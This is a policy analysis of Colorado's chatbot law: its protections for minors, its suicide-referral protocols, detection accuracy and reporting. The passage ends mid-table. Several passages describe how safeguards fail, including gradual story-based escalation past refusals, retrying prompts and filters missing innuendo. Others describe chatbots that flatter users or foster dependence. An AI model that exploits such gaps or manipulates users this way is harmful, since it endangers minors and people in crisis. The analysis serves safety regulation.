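Once an operator knows that a user is under 18, it must limit what the chatbot writes, how the app rewards the user for coming back, and what information the service keeps, in addition to telling the user that the chatbot is AI. The legislature set a different legal standard for almost every one of these duties, and Rule 11 of the department's August draft explains most of them.

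| Subject | What the operator must do for known minors | What draft Rule 11 adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards | Not give points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals with the intent to increase use | A list of rewards, and evidence of their effect |
| Sexual content | Take technically feasible measures to prevent it | Seven factors |
| Prompts about sexual conduct with a minor | Have a protocol for the chatbot to stop engaging | Nothing |
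| Simulated emotional dependence or isolation | Take reasonable measures to prevent it | Four factors, and six behaviours to test for |
| Privacy and account settings | Offer tools to the minor and to a parent | Protective default settings |

The Colorado General Assembly's official summary also applies the "technically feasible" standard to emotional dependence. The Colorado Department of Law, however, cites a separate provision of the act for emotional dependence, with a "reasonable" standard. The House's version of the bill also separated the two duties, so the summary probably combines them for brevity.

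### Points, streaks and spinning wheels

The wording of the ban on rewards has not changed since the Colorado General Assembly received the bill in February. The ban applies only when a company gives points or similar rewards, does so at unpredictable intervals, and intends to increase engagement.

The reason for singling out unpredictable rewards comes from animal experiments. In the mid-twentieth century, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and his colleagues trained pigeons and rats to peck a disc or press a lever for food. When the food came after a varying number of responses, the animals worked fast and steadily, and kept going long after the food stopped. One explanation is that a failure gives them little information. If every press has produced food so far, a single failure suggests that something has changed. If each press has a one-in-ten chance of producing food, ten presses in a row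 will fail about 35% of the time, so ten failures are only weak evidence that the food has stopped. Slot machines work in a similar way, and a chatbot app could too, by unlocking a rare character after some conversations but not others.

Predictable rewards can also hold a teenager's attention. Someone with a 60-day login streak has something to lose by skipping a day, even though the app announced every badge in advance. The act's wording does not seem to cover predictable rewards. When the governor signed the bill, Healthier Colorado described the ban more broadly, saying that operators cannot use "points, streaks, badges, or rewards" to intentionally increase engagement, without mentioning unpredictability.

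The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law counts login streaks, badges, leaderboards, trivia games, prize wheels and extra features that users unlock by spending more time on the service as "points or similar rewards". This list explains only one of the ban's three conditions. A badge on the seventh day of a login streak is a reward, but it arrives when the user expects it. The draft's test also refers to "variable reinforcement", the psychologists' term for rewards that vary, so the department does not appear to have dropped the condition that rewards come at unpredictable intervals. A daily prize wheel is harder to classify. If some spins win nothing, the wins come at unpredictable intervals. If every spin wins something and only the size of the prize varies, the interval is always one day, and a company could argue that the ban does not apply.

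Intent is usually hard to prove without a company's internal documents. The draft would let the department consider a reward's effects instead, such as longer sessions or more frequent visits. These effects are useful evidence because companies routinely measure them when testing a feature, and a company that kept the feature after seeing them would struggle to call them accidental.

The larger limitation is that a chatbot hardly needs points. The conversation is the main attraction, and its quality varies from one reply to the next, so a user who asks for another version of a reply may get something funnier or more affectionate. This resembles an unpredictable reward, but calling a sentence "similar" to points would stretch the word. The ban also leaves out:

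- replies that end with a question or a cliffhanger
- notifications that invite the user back
- flattery and constant agreement
- characters that are available at any hour and never tire of the user

Some of these could breach the duty on emotional dependence, depending on the wording. A notification that reads "I've been so lonely without you" is much more likely to breach it than one that reads "Your story continues".

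Colorado's general privacy law covers part of this gap. Its 2024 amendments restrict design features that "significantly increase, sustain, or extend" a minor's use of a service, according to the law blog Byte Back (2025). That wording could cover a login streak even if the streak is predictable. However, the Colorado General Assembly's *Colo. Rev. Stat. § 6-1-1308.5* allows these features with consent, which a parent has to give only if the minor is under 13 (a "child" in the privacy law). A 14-year-old can therefore consent to them without a parent.

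### What counts as sexual content

The House's version, published by the Colorado General Assembly, required measures to prevent a chatbot from producing text, images or sound depicting sexually explicit conduct, telling a minor that they should engage in such conduct, or having "erotic or sexually explicit interactions" with a minor. The August draft repeats the House version's three verbs, "producing, generating, or engaging", so the signed act probably has the same structure.

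The House's text took its definition of sexually explicit conduct from the federal law on child sexual abuse images. That definition covers real or simulated sexual acts and certain displays of the body. It is narrow enough that a chatbot could describe a kiss without depicting such conduct. The word "erotic", which the House's text did not define, widens the duty to cover conversations that arouse without describing a sexual act. The duty would cover most of what Juliana Peralta's mother describes with or without that word.

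The signed act also covers "intimate digital depictions", which were not in the House's version. In Colorado law the term broadly means realistic sexual images, made or altered with software, of an identifiable person. This addition protects people who may never have used the chatbot, such as a girl whose classmate asks it for a fake nude picture of her.

The law's treatment of sex education is less clear. Read literally, it would treat a plain explanation of intercourse for a 15-year-old's biology homework as a textual depiction of a sexual act. A sensible regulator would not pursue a company over this, but a cautious company might block the whole subject. The House's version protected access to information under the state constitution's abortion provision and a state law on reproductive health care, and the official summary describes a similar clause in the signed act. That clause should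 cover a question about contraception or abortion, but it offers less protection for a teenager's question about whether what happened at a party was assault.

### When the chatbot must stop

The protocol for stopping could also affect that teenager. According to the official summary, it has the chatbot "stop engaging" when a user's prompt concerns sexual conduct with a minor. The protocol was not in the version that passed the House in April. It probably came from Senator Kyle Mullica's floor amendment, which was meant to apply even if the chatbot had raised the subject. But the summary mentions only prompts from users. If the act's wording is equally narrow, the protocol would not help a child who had written nothing sexual, and the operator's only duty in that case would be to take technically feasible measures.

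Ending the conversation is a sound response to a user who wants sexual role-play, because it prevents repeated attempts. If a model refuses once and keeps chatting, the earlier messages stay in its context, and a persistent user may get a different answer after several tries.

A child who tells a chatbot that an adult is sexually abusing them has written a prompt about sexual conduct with a minor. A crude filter would treat the disclosure like a request for role-play and end the conversation, and the child might conclude that they had done something wrong. A better protocol would stop the sexual exchange and give the child a short message with the number of a child-abuse hotline. Nothing in the official summary prevents a company from doing this. The August draft has no provision on the protocol, so companies must decide whether "stop engaging" means closing the conversation, refusing the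 subject or temporarily locking the account. The department could settle the most important point by adding one sentence about children who report abuse.

### Simulated dependence and isolation

The duty on emotional dependence covers any response that "simulates emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". In the House's version this included preventing three kinds of output:

- an explicit claim that the chatbot is human or sentient
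- a statement that simulates "a romantic or sexual innuendo"
- role-play of a romance between an adult and a minor

The word "simulates" means that the duty, read strictly, limits how a chatbot writes and not its effect on the user. A chatbot that writes "I can't cope when you leave" simulates dependence on the child. But a patient, friendly chatbot could leave a child unable to get through an evening without it and never write a needy sentence. At one point the August draft refers to a response that "stimulates" emotional dependence. This is almost certainly a typing error, but that word would better describe what worried the legislators.

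The list has a gap for romance between users and characters of the same age. If a 15-year-old talks to a character who is also 15, the role-play is not between an adult and a minor. "Innuendo" usually means a hint, so a plain "I love you" might not be covered by that item either. The operator would still have to consider the general wording about dependence, which is not limited to the three examples.

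Draft Rule 11 makes the duty more concrete. The department would consider whether a company had regularly tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors, whether the safeguards still worked after updates, whether the company monitored its service and acted on users' reports, and whether it fixed weaknesses promptly. The tests should cover chatbots that:

- suggest that they are human
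- claim to be in a romance between an adult and a minor
- encourage a minor to withdraw from parents or trusted adults
- encourage a minor to keep the conversations secret
- present themselves as the child's main relationship, or as uniquely able to understand the child
- use loneliness, guilt or distress to keep the child talking

The item on secrecy partly revives the ban that Chris Richardson proposed in a failed House amendment. Under the draft, an operator would not automatically be in breach if its chatbot encouraged secrecy, but it would have a weak defence if it had never tested for this.

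The item on guilt and loneliness would cover a chatbot that answers a child's goodbye by pleading that it will be lonely. A company could test for this by saying goodbye in many trial conversations and counting the replies that try to keep the conversation going.

### How companies apply these limits, and how they fail

A company usually combines several safeguards. It can train the model to decline sexual requests and to encourage contact with friends and family. Before every conversation, it can give the model written instructions that the user normally does not see. It can run a filter, a separate program that scores each message or reply and blocks those above a threshold. It can also put all known minors in a version of the service with stricter settings, fewer chatbot characters or no open-ended chat.

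Each safeguard has typical weaknesses. Training makes unwanted replies less likely but not impossible, and a long story can lead in small steps to content the model would have refused to write if asked directly. The model processes the company's instructions together with the character's description and everything the user has written, so the instructions can lose influence as the conversation grows. Filters miss slang, misspellings and innuendo, and they may perform worse in languages other than English. A version for teenagers protects only the teenagers the company has identified.

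A good system still produces some bad replies. Suppose a service sends minors 2 million replies a day, and its training keeps sexual content out of all but one in 1,000. That leaves 2,000 replies with sexual content, and a filter that catches 95% of them still lets 100 reach children. In practice the number could be higher, because the safeguards are not independent. A phrase indirect enough to get past the model's training may also get past the filter. The company could lower the filter's threshold, but the filter would then block more conversations about health, novels and abuse.

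Emotional dependence is harder to filter than sexual content. "I'm always here for you" is kind when a chatbot says it once, but it may become harmful when repeated every night for three months. A filter that checks one reply at a time cannot detect that pattern, so a company has to analyse a child's conversations over weeks. This difficulty is a good argument for the lower standard of "reasonable" measures.

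Colorado's law requires companies to take certain measures, so the 100 sexual replies in the invented example would not each automatically be a violation. A company that had taken every required measure would not break the law if its chatbot still produced some prohibited replies. The dispute over the act's wording is about how much a company must do to comply.

### What "technically feasible" requires

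The parents who opposed the bill think companies will decide for themselves what is "technically feasible". Lori Schott told Wilson that "if it's not technically feasible to implement safety, they're not going to do it". The parents object to "reasonable" for the same reason. Healthier Colorado argues instead that the only question is whether a system is capable of something, "without factoring in economic or operational considerations", so companies must exhaust every effort available. The sponsors defended the language by saying it mirrored existing duties on landlords and on companies that hold consumers' data.

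The sponsors' comparison works well for the word "reasonable". Courts have long experience in judging what a reasonable company would have done, and they do not simply accept the company's opinion. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Adding Data Protections for a Minor's Online Activity* (2024), the privacy amendments of 2024 began as a bill requiring companies to use "reasonable care" to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors. The bill's two lead sponsors in the House were Javier Mabrey and Lisa Frizell, who as a senator in 2026 complained that the chatbot bill let companies avoid responsibility.

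Older uses of the phrase "technically feasible" give a court little help in deciding how much prevention of sexual content is enough. Colorado's privacy law, for example, entitles people to a copy of their data in a readily usable format where that is technically feasible. Whether a company can export a file in a common format is close to a yes-or-no question. Preventing a language model from writing something sexual is a matter of degree, because each safeguard reduces the number of bad replies but none brings it to zero.

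Taken literally, Healthier Colorado's reading has no obvious limit, because it is technically feasible to have an employee approve every reply before a child sees it, or to switch the chatbot off. The wording also does not clearly require companies to exhaust every effort. The House's version required an operator to institute "technically feasible measures", not *all* such measures. A company with a basic filter could argue that the filter is a feasible measure and that its duty ends there. This weakness is more serious than the one the parents emphasise, because the company would not need to claim that anything was impossible.

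The draft rule answers much of this. Among the seven factors that the department would consider are:

- whether other companies already use comparable safeguards
- whether technology on the market could substantially reduce the risk
- whether an alternative could meaningfully reduce the risk if the preferred safeguard is unavailable
- whether advances in technology call for a fresh look at what is feasible

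The other three concern testing, monitoring and records. A company should be able to produce documents showing that it tested a measure, found its limits, considered alternatives and concluded that "additional safeguards were not technically feasible". The quoted phrase implies that a company must keep adding safeguards until no more are feasible, which is close to Healthier Colorado's position.

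The draft contradicts the parents' main point. The department would compare a company with its competitors and with products on the market, so the company's own belief about what is feasible would not decide the question. If one large chatbot service screens every reply to a minor, another will find it hard to claim that screening is impossible. The comparison with competitors is weak only where the whole industry is lax, and the factor on available technology partly addresses that problem.

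The two standards differ most on cost. If a second model that checked each reply doubled the cost of running the service and added a second's delay, a company might argue that it went beyond "reasonable" measures, especially if it prevented few bad replies. Healthier Colorado reads "technically feasible" as requiring the company to install it. The draft does not list cost among its seven factors, although its rule on age estimation expressly lets the department consider a company's size and finances. The omission looks deliberate. If so, the House made the duty stricter when it changed "reasonable" to "technically feasible", contrary to what the parents feared.

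The draft's boldest provision lists "choosing not to deploy" the chatbot as an alternative. A company could object, with some force, that a duty to take measures within a service assumes that the service exists, and that the legislature would have said so if it had wanted to keep some chatbots away from minors. The department could reply that this wording is only one factor, and that an operator can always move minors to a more limited version.

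Enforcing these limits depends on the department seeing the evidence. The act's required annual reports cover suicide and self-harm, so a company need not report how often its chatbot sends sexual messages to children. The tests and records in Rule 11 would stay with the company until an investigator asked for them. In a comment on the suicide reports, EPIC and its allies told the department that the public already relies on AI companies' own safety figures, which companies may manipulate to make their chatbots look safer. The problem is worse where no report is required. Cases will probably come mainly from parents' complaints and tests by outside groups.

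### Memory, training data and parents

The remaining duty gives minors control over two uses of their information. The House's version required operators to let them decide whether the chatbot keeps information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones, and whether the company uses their personal data to train its AI.

The draft would turn both off by default. Most people leave default settings alone, so this may affect more teenagers than the tools themselves. It is also the part of Rule 11 that a company could most easily challenge, because the House's text required the ability to control these settings but did not specify their defaults.

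Turning off memory could reduce attachment more than the ban on rewards, because a companion that remembers a user's exams, quarrels and favourite songs is easier to mistake for a friend than one that starts afresh each day. But a chatbot without memory may have no record that the same child described being bullied yesterday. The draft lets companies keep data for the minimum period necessary to meet a safety obligation, including safeguarding a minor. A company could therefore check several weeks of conversations for signs of harm while the chatbot itself remembers none of them, which the child might reasonably find surprising.

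Switching off training on a child's messages affects only future training. The draft states that nothing in its privacy rule requires a company to retrain or alter a model, so what a model has already learned from those messages can remain in it.

Parents also get tools to manage these settings, and their entitlement is the same whatever the minor's age. The House's version had two identically worded clauses, one for children under 13 and one for older minors, which the Senate committee merged in amendment L.019.

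The parental tools cover settings, and neither the House's text nor the draft gives parents a right to read the conversations. Many parents would want that right after a case like Juliana's, but a teenager who knows that a parent can read everything may stop asking about sexuality or trouble at home. The draft also does not specify how a company should confirm that an adult is the child's parent, or whose choice applies when a 16-year-old turns memory on and a parent turns it off. A parent can use the tools only after learning that the child has an account.

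## What a chatbot must do when a user speaks of suicide or self-harm

From 1 January 2027, an operator must have a protocol for responding to user prompts about suicidal ideation or self-harm. Suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, from a passing wish to be dead to a definite plan. The protocol covers users of every age, including any child whom the operator's age checks have mistaken for an adult. It must refer the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or crisis text line, and include "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators".

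### From reasonable efforts to a required referral

According to the bill texts published by the Colorado General Assembly, the February version required the protocol to include only "reasonable efforts" to give a response that referred the user to a crisis service, and it required no escalation procedures. The version that the House amended on 20 April made the referral a required part of the protocol and was the first to include escalation procedures.

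The Senate kept both changes. FPF's *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026), the think tank's July letter to the attorney general, lists referral and escalation as parts of the enacted protocol. Tobey and colleagues name Colorado, Georgia and Oregon as the states whose laws require escalation.

It is less certain whether the signed act still excludes the police as a crisis service. The February and April versions both described the crisis service as "not including a law enforcement agency". The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the signed act and the final fiscal note from the Colorado Legislative Council Staff don't mention this exclusion. But each describes the protocol in a single phrase, so the omission is weak evidence that senators removed the exclusion.

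If the exclusion is still there, it limits only what counts as a referral. A company could not comply by telling a suicidal user to call the police, but the exclusion does not stop the company from calling them itself. Legislators probably wanted to spare people in crisis a visit from armed officers, and to avoid making them afraid to speak. A referral to the 988 line can still lead to such a visit, because its counsellors can ask for emergency services when they think a life is in immediate danger. The service says this happens in fewer than 2% of calls.

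As with the limits on sexual content, a single failure would not automatically be a violation, because the law requires a company to "implement" a protocol. But if a company's system missed half of all plain statements of suicidal intent, the attorney general could fairly argue that the company had not implemented its protocol.

In the House's version, the provision on the suicide protocol does not expressly forbid a chatbot to encourage suicide. Prevention comes up only in the provision on annual reports, which requires a company to describe "any protocols" it has implemented to prevent responses about suicidal ideation or self-harm actions. FPF describes the signed act in much the same way. Read literally, this would let a company with no such protocol report that it had none. Admitting that would be reckless while families are suing over such responses, but the act most clearly requires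 a referral, and the allegation in Austin Gordon's case was about what else the chatbot wrote.

### Which messages count

The act applies to prompts "regarding" suicidal ideation or self-harm. That wording is broad enough to cover a user who wants to die, a nurse studying for an exam, a novelist with a suicidal character and a girl worried about her friend. A referral would be useful to the girl, since 988 also takes calls from people who are worried about someone else, but the nurse wouldn't need one. The act requires the protocol to include a referral but does not clearly require one after every such prompt, so a company can probably omit it when answering the nurse.

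The act defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without the intent to cause death. It does not name eating disorders, substance misuse or distress that poses no immediate danger, and FPF asked the department to clarify how companies should treat them. Some other states' protocols expressly cover eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. One Colorado company could decide that a teenager who is starving herself is injuring herself intentionally, while another could read the definition more narrowly. The department's August draft rules would not settle the question.

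### From a message to a referral

#### Detecting risk

Detection usually starts with a classifier, which scores messages for signs of risk. A crude classifier looks for words such as "suicide", so it also flags jokes about homework that contain them. A better one is a language model trained on examples that people have labelled as risky or harmless.

Suicidal thinking is harder to detect when a user expresses it indirectly. "Everyone would be fine without me" could be a sign of suicidal thinking or a complaint about a group project. As evidence of this difficulty, FPF cites *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), in which Tong Li and colleagues tested eight language models on 1,308 examples of suicidal thinking expressed only indirectly. The models often failed to recognise it. FPF concluded that the rules should not imply that a company can know for certain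 whether a user is suicidal. It wanted companies to be judged on whether they have a reasonable, documented process.

Some risk, like emotional dependence, is visible only across many messages. Suppose a classifier flags any message that scores above 70 out of 100. In one evening, a user could send six messages about not sleeping, a break-up and being a burden, each scoring between 40 and 60. None would trigger an alert, although anyone who read all six would worry. To catch this, a company has to score longer stretches of conversation, or keep a running estimate of risk that rises with each message and carries over to the next day.

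Detecting risk means analysing and storing some of the most sensitive things people write. Colorado's privacy law generally favours collecting less of this data and limiting its further use. The act doesn't specify what data a company may use to detect risk, how long it may keep the data, or what limits apply once it finds a sign of crisis. The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that lawmakers might need to settle these questions.

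#### Choosing a reply

When the classifier flags a message, the company's software can let the model answer normally, have it ask what the user meant, switch to a reply written for a crisis, or hand the conversation to a more capable model.

When a message is ambiguous, it is often sensible to ask the user directly about suicide. Research does not support the fear that asking will put the idea into someone's head. *Does Asking About Suicide and Related Behaviours Induce Suicidal Ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. In those studies, people or questionnaires did the asking, so the finding may not fully apply to chatbots.

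#### Showing the referral

As with the AI notices, a fixed panel is more reliable than a reply from the language model, which may omit the hotline's number or get it wrong. A phone number alone counts as a referral under the act, but a panel can also have buttons for calling and texting. Texting helps a teenager who does not want to be overheard, and 988 accepts texts and online chats as well as calls.

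#### Escalating

The act does not define "repeated or severe crisis indicators", so the Colorado Department of Law proposed a definition in its August draft. Indicators would count as repeated if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service, and as severe if they reflect a heightened level of risk, as assessed with an "evidence-based method". The draft's examples of such methods include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire.

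The Columbia scale and the PHQ-9 question are methods for questioning people. The Columbia scale's questions range from whether someone has wished to be dead to whether they intend to act on a plan. The PHQ-9 question covers how often, over the past two weeks, someone has had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. A classifier that only scores messages doesn't ask these questions. A company could have its chatbot ask them, which would follow the method but would be odd coming from a fictional character. Or it could train a classifier to sort messages into the scale's categories. It should then test the classifier separately, because researchers validated the scale on people's answers to set questions.

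Some people live with suicidal thoughts for years and might mention them to a chatbot every week without being in more danger than usual. Under the draft's definition of "repeated", each mention could call for escalation. But repeated mentions are also what a company most needs to notice, given the more than 50 that Juliana Peralta's mother described.

In the House's version of the bill, the requirement to use evidence-based methods applies to how companies measure suicidal ideation for their annual reports, and the August draft cites the same provision of the signed act. Healthier Colorado (2026) was therefore generous when it described the bill, in a press release as it passed, as mandating "evidence-based response protocols". The draft's definition of severe indicators would extend the requirement to escalation, but it would not require companies to show that their replies help. Oregon's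 law goes further, requiring clinical best practices and expertise to shape what the chatbot does when a user remains suicidal after getting crisis resources.

### Why most alerts may be false

As with age checks, even a good detector can be wrong about most of what it flags when real cases are rare. In an example with invented figures, a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 show a risk of suicide or self-harm. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

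| | Show risk | Do not show risk | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the 11,335 alerts are correct, and the false alerts outnumber the real cases by more than six to one. For half of the alerts to be correct while the detector still catches 90% of the real cases, it could wrongly flag only about one in 740 ordinary conversations.

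Missing a conversation about suicide or self-harm can do far more harm than raising a false alert. In each of the 150 missed conversations, someone who may be in danger gets no referral, and the chatbot carries on in whatever tone the conversation has taken. An unneeded hotline number usually causes only a moment's irritation, so it is reasonable to accept thousands of false alerts if all they do is display a panel. But people who see the panel every time they mention a sad film may stop noticing it, and those who want to avoid it may learn to hide how they feel.

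An alert carries more risk if it does more than show the user a phone number. A message to a parent could endanger a child who was writing about abuse at home, and a police visit could frighten or injure someone who was writing a short story. A company should therefore need little evidence to show a phone number, but much more before it contacts anyone.

A second check can reduce false alerts. Suppose a slower, more careful model rereads all 11,335 flagged conversations and dismisses 90% of the false alerts but also 5% of the correct ones. About 2,280 alerts remain, and 56% of them are correct, but another 67 or so conversations are missed. The company could still show the hotline number after the first alert and use the second check only to decide whether to escalate, so the people in those 67 conversations would at least see the number.

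The example's rate of 1,500 in a million is close to a real estimate. OpenAI (2025), in *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations*, estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. Both figures depend on the company's own definitions and detection methods, and OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the estimates a lot. The figures are only a rough match for the example because they cover users and messages, while the example counts conversations.

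### What companies decide for themselves

In June, the Colorado Department of Law's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189)* (2026) asked the public what should inform standards for these protocols. FPF answered that the department should set out minimum elements without prescribing a single approach. The August draft set no minimum elements. The department's statement of purpose explains the draft rule by rule, and none of the rules covers what a protocol must contain. The closest is a list of details that a company might include when it describes its protocol to the department each year. The interim draft of 6 October, to which Crenshaw's comments respond, may have changed this.

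The list is still a useful guide to what the department thinks a serious protocol covers. It includes how the company tells real risk from figurative language, whether and when a person reviews a case, and when the company contacts emergency services or the police. The company would also describe any circumstances in which it detects risk but neither offers a crisis resource nor involves a person, and explain why, so the department evidently expects some such cases.

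#### Whether the chatbot keeps talking

The act does not require the chatbot to end the conversation, unlike the protocol on sexual conduct with a minor, under which the chatbot must stop engaging. A company could lock the conversation after showing the hotline number, let the model continue under stricter instructions, or change nothing. Locking the conversation prevents the model from writing something harmful later in it, but also shuts out a person who has just admitted to wanting to die. Changing nothing is the worst choice, because the model then bases its next replies on a text full of despair.

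#### Whether a person reviews the case

Neither the act nor the August draft requires "escalation" to include review by a person. A company could escalate by showing the number again in larger type. One reason for leaving this open is the work that human review would take. In the example above, spending five minutes on each of the 11,335 alerts would take about 945 hours per million conversations. The second check would reduce that to about 190 hours, which a large company could staff more easily than a small one. Reviews would also need to be quick, because a review on Monday is of little use to someone who was in danger on Saturday night.

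Human review also reduces users' privacy. People often tell a chatbot things because no person is listening, and some would write less if they knew a stranger might read their messages.

#### Whether anyone tells a parent

The act gives parents tools to manage a child's settings, but neither the suicide provision in the House's version nor the list in the August draft mentions parents. OpenAI voluntarily went further in September 2025, when it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. If its systems detect that a teenager may be in acute distress, a small team reviews the case and can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. The company has also said it will try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who has suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it cannot reach the parents and harm is imminent.

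Notifying parents would protect a child whose parents are supportive and have linked their accounts. For other children, the company would have to find out who the parents were, and it could not know whether telling them was safe. A statute that required notice in every case would have to account for children whose parent is the reason for the crisis. Colorado's law leaves the decision to companies, which may have less experience making it than a school counsellor.

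For adults, the main question is whether a company must tell the police. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. Neither the House's text nor the August draft would require it to start.

### How chatbots have answered in tests

The most useful published test for this purpose compared chatbots with clinicians. For *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions about suicide and had 13 clinical experts rate the risk of answering each one directly, on five levels from very low to very high. They then put every question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, producing 9,000 replies.

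As the clinicians would have wanted, ChatGPT and Claude directly answered questions of very low risk, such as requests for statistics, but not those of very high risk. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Gemini was the least likely to answer directly, even when a question was harmless.

A protocol is most useful in this middle range, because a company can handle the extremes with fairly simple rules. The researchers tested only single questions with no prior conversation, the easiest case for a chatbot's safety training. The companies have also replaced those models several times since, so the results show a typical weakness rather than how a chatbot would perform today.

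OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping People When They Need It Most* (2025) that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. A company has little reason to invent such a fault in its own product, so the admission is good evidence that the fault existed. OpenAI did not say how often it occurred.

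Two months later, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91% of the time in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. It also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a separate set of long conversations. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so failures should be rarer in ordinary use than these figures suggest. But it also wrote the standards and ran the tests, and an automated system graded the first set.

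According to the same report, mental health clinicians who judged replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, which is a reason for caution about any single score. If clinicians disagree on about a quarter of the replies, a regulator will find it hard to say which ones show that a protocol has failed.

Healthier Colorado campaigned for the bill with a different statistic, from a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open*. It said that millions of young Americans had turned to generative AI for mental health advice and that more than 40% were never directed to professional help or crisis resources. The figure covers young people seeking any mental health advice, perhaps about exam nerves or a break-up, and many of them did not need a hotline. It shows that chatbots often give such advice without mentioning human help, but it does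 not measure how often they fail someone who is suicidal.

### Whether a referral does any good

A referral can help only if the person uses the service and the service helps them. The evidence that these services help is better than the evidence that people use them after a referral, but neither is conclusive.

In *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes, Part 2*, Gould, Kalafat and colleagues (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal people at the start and end of their calls to US crisis lines. Callers were less suicidal by the end. The researchers reached 380 of them again in the following weeks and found that their hopelessness and psychological pain had continued to fall. The study had no comparison group because denying callers help would have been unethical. People often seek help at their worst moment and would have felt somewhat better later anyway, though this is a weaker explanation for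 the improvement within a single call. The study also included only people who had already decided to ring.

Many people who see a referral to crisis services do not follow it. The closest study to Colorado's requirement is *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform for Increasing the Use of Crisis Services* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), which took place on Koko, a mental health app where users support one another. When software identified a post that suggested a crisis, the app offered the writer crisis services, much as a chatbot will have to. Only about 22% of these writers said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reasons people gave for not using them were that they "just want to chat" or that their thoughts were too intense.

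The researchers randomly assigned some users to receive, along with the referral, a brief automated exchange that asked what was putting them off and responded to it. Among those who answered a follow-up a few hours later, users who got this exchange were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service. Only 41% answered the follow-up, their use of crisis services was self-reported, and the trial did not measure whether anyone came to less harm. Still, it is direct evidence that the way software makes a referral affects whether people act on it.

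It also bears on a criticism of the reflexive hotline message, in which a chatbot that has been warm for an hour abruptly gives a number and won't say more. *"It Happened to Be the Perfect Thing"* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had used AI chatbots for their mental health. Some had found a kind of emotional sanctuary in the chatbots, and they were upset when a safety measure interrupted it, which felt like rejection. The study can't show how common this feeling is, because its sample was 19 volunteers, most of them pleased with their chatbots.

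The criticism fits clinical practice, where giving someone a phone number is only a small part of treatment. When a patient mentions suicide, good practice is to ask about it and then make a plan together that covers the warning signs, what has helped before and whom to call. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) compared suicidal patients at nine hospital emergency departments. Over six months, about 3% of those who made such a plan and got follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with about 5% of those who got the usual care. The hospitals did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

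The case for bluntly handing the user over to a human is that a chatbot is not a clinician and should not act as one. It cannot hear that someone has been drinking or stay on the line until a friend arrives. It tends to agree with the user, and its safeguards may weaken as the conversation gets long and serious. A company may also profit from keeping people talking. On this view, a handover is the safest thing a chatbot can do, even if it feels cold.

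This is a strong argument against letting a chatbot manage a crisis alone, but a much weaker one against a chatbot that gives the number, asks what is stopping the person from using it, and keeps talking with them while they decide. The Koko trial tested something close to that, using simple scripted software that could not improvise. A company in Colorado could do the same cheaply, but giving only the number would also satisfy the act.

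## Annual reports, the attorney general's rules and penalties

The act lets companies design their own suicide protocols, so the public will depend on the companies' annual reports and the attorney general to learn whether the protocols work. The reports begin on 1 July 2027.

### What companies must report

Under the House's version of the bill, published by the Colorado General Assembly, each operator would send the attorney general:

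- the number of times it issued a crisis referral in the preceding calendar year
- any protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation or self-harm
- any protocols for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or self-harm actions
- any further measures that the attorney general considers necessary to judge whether the safeguards are effective and reliable

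The February bill had only the first three items. The Colorado Attorney General quotes the fourth item from the signed act, so the Senate probably kept the whole list. In the House's version, a report could not include personal information about any user.

The department must publish information from the reports on its website, but the House's text gave no deadline and referred only to "data from reports". That phrase clearly covers a count of referrals but may not cover a description of a company's protocol, so the public could see the numbers without learning how the company produced them.

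A second provision could limit what even the department receives. According to the Colorado General Assembly, nothing in the signed act requires an operator to disclose confidential information. A company has a fair reason to keep some details private, because a user who knew which phrases trigger an alert could avoid them. But a company could also label its whole protocol proprietary and submit only a paragraph of generalities. The attorney general could respond that the legislature did not intend to require a report that companies could leave empty.

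### What a count of referrals can show

A high count could mean that a company is good at noticing people in danger, or that its software shows a hotline number to many people who aren't, such as those who mention a sad film. This example uses invented figures to compare three services, each with a million conversations, 1,500 of which show a risk of suicide or self-harm.

| Service | Risky conversations caught | Other conversations wrongly flagged | Referrals reported | Risky conversations missed |
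| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 0.1% | About 2,350 | 150 |
| B | 90% | 1% | 11,335 | 150 |
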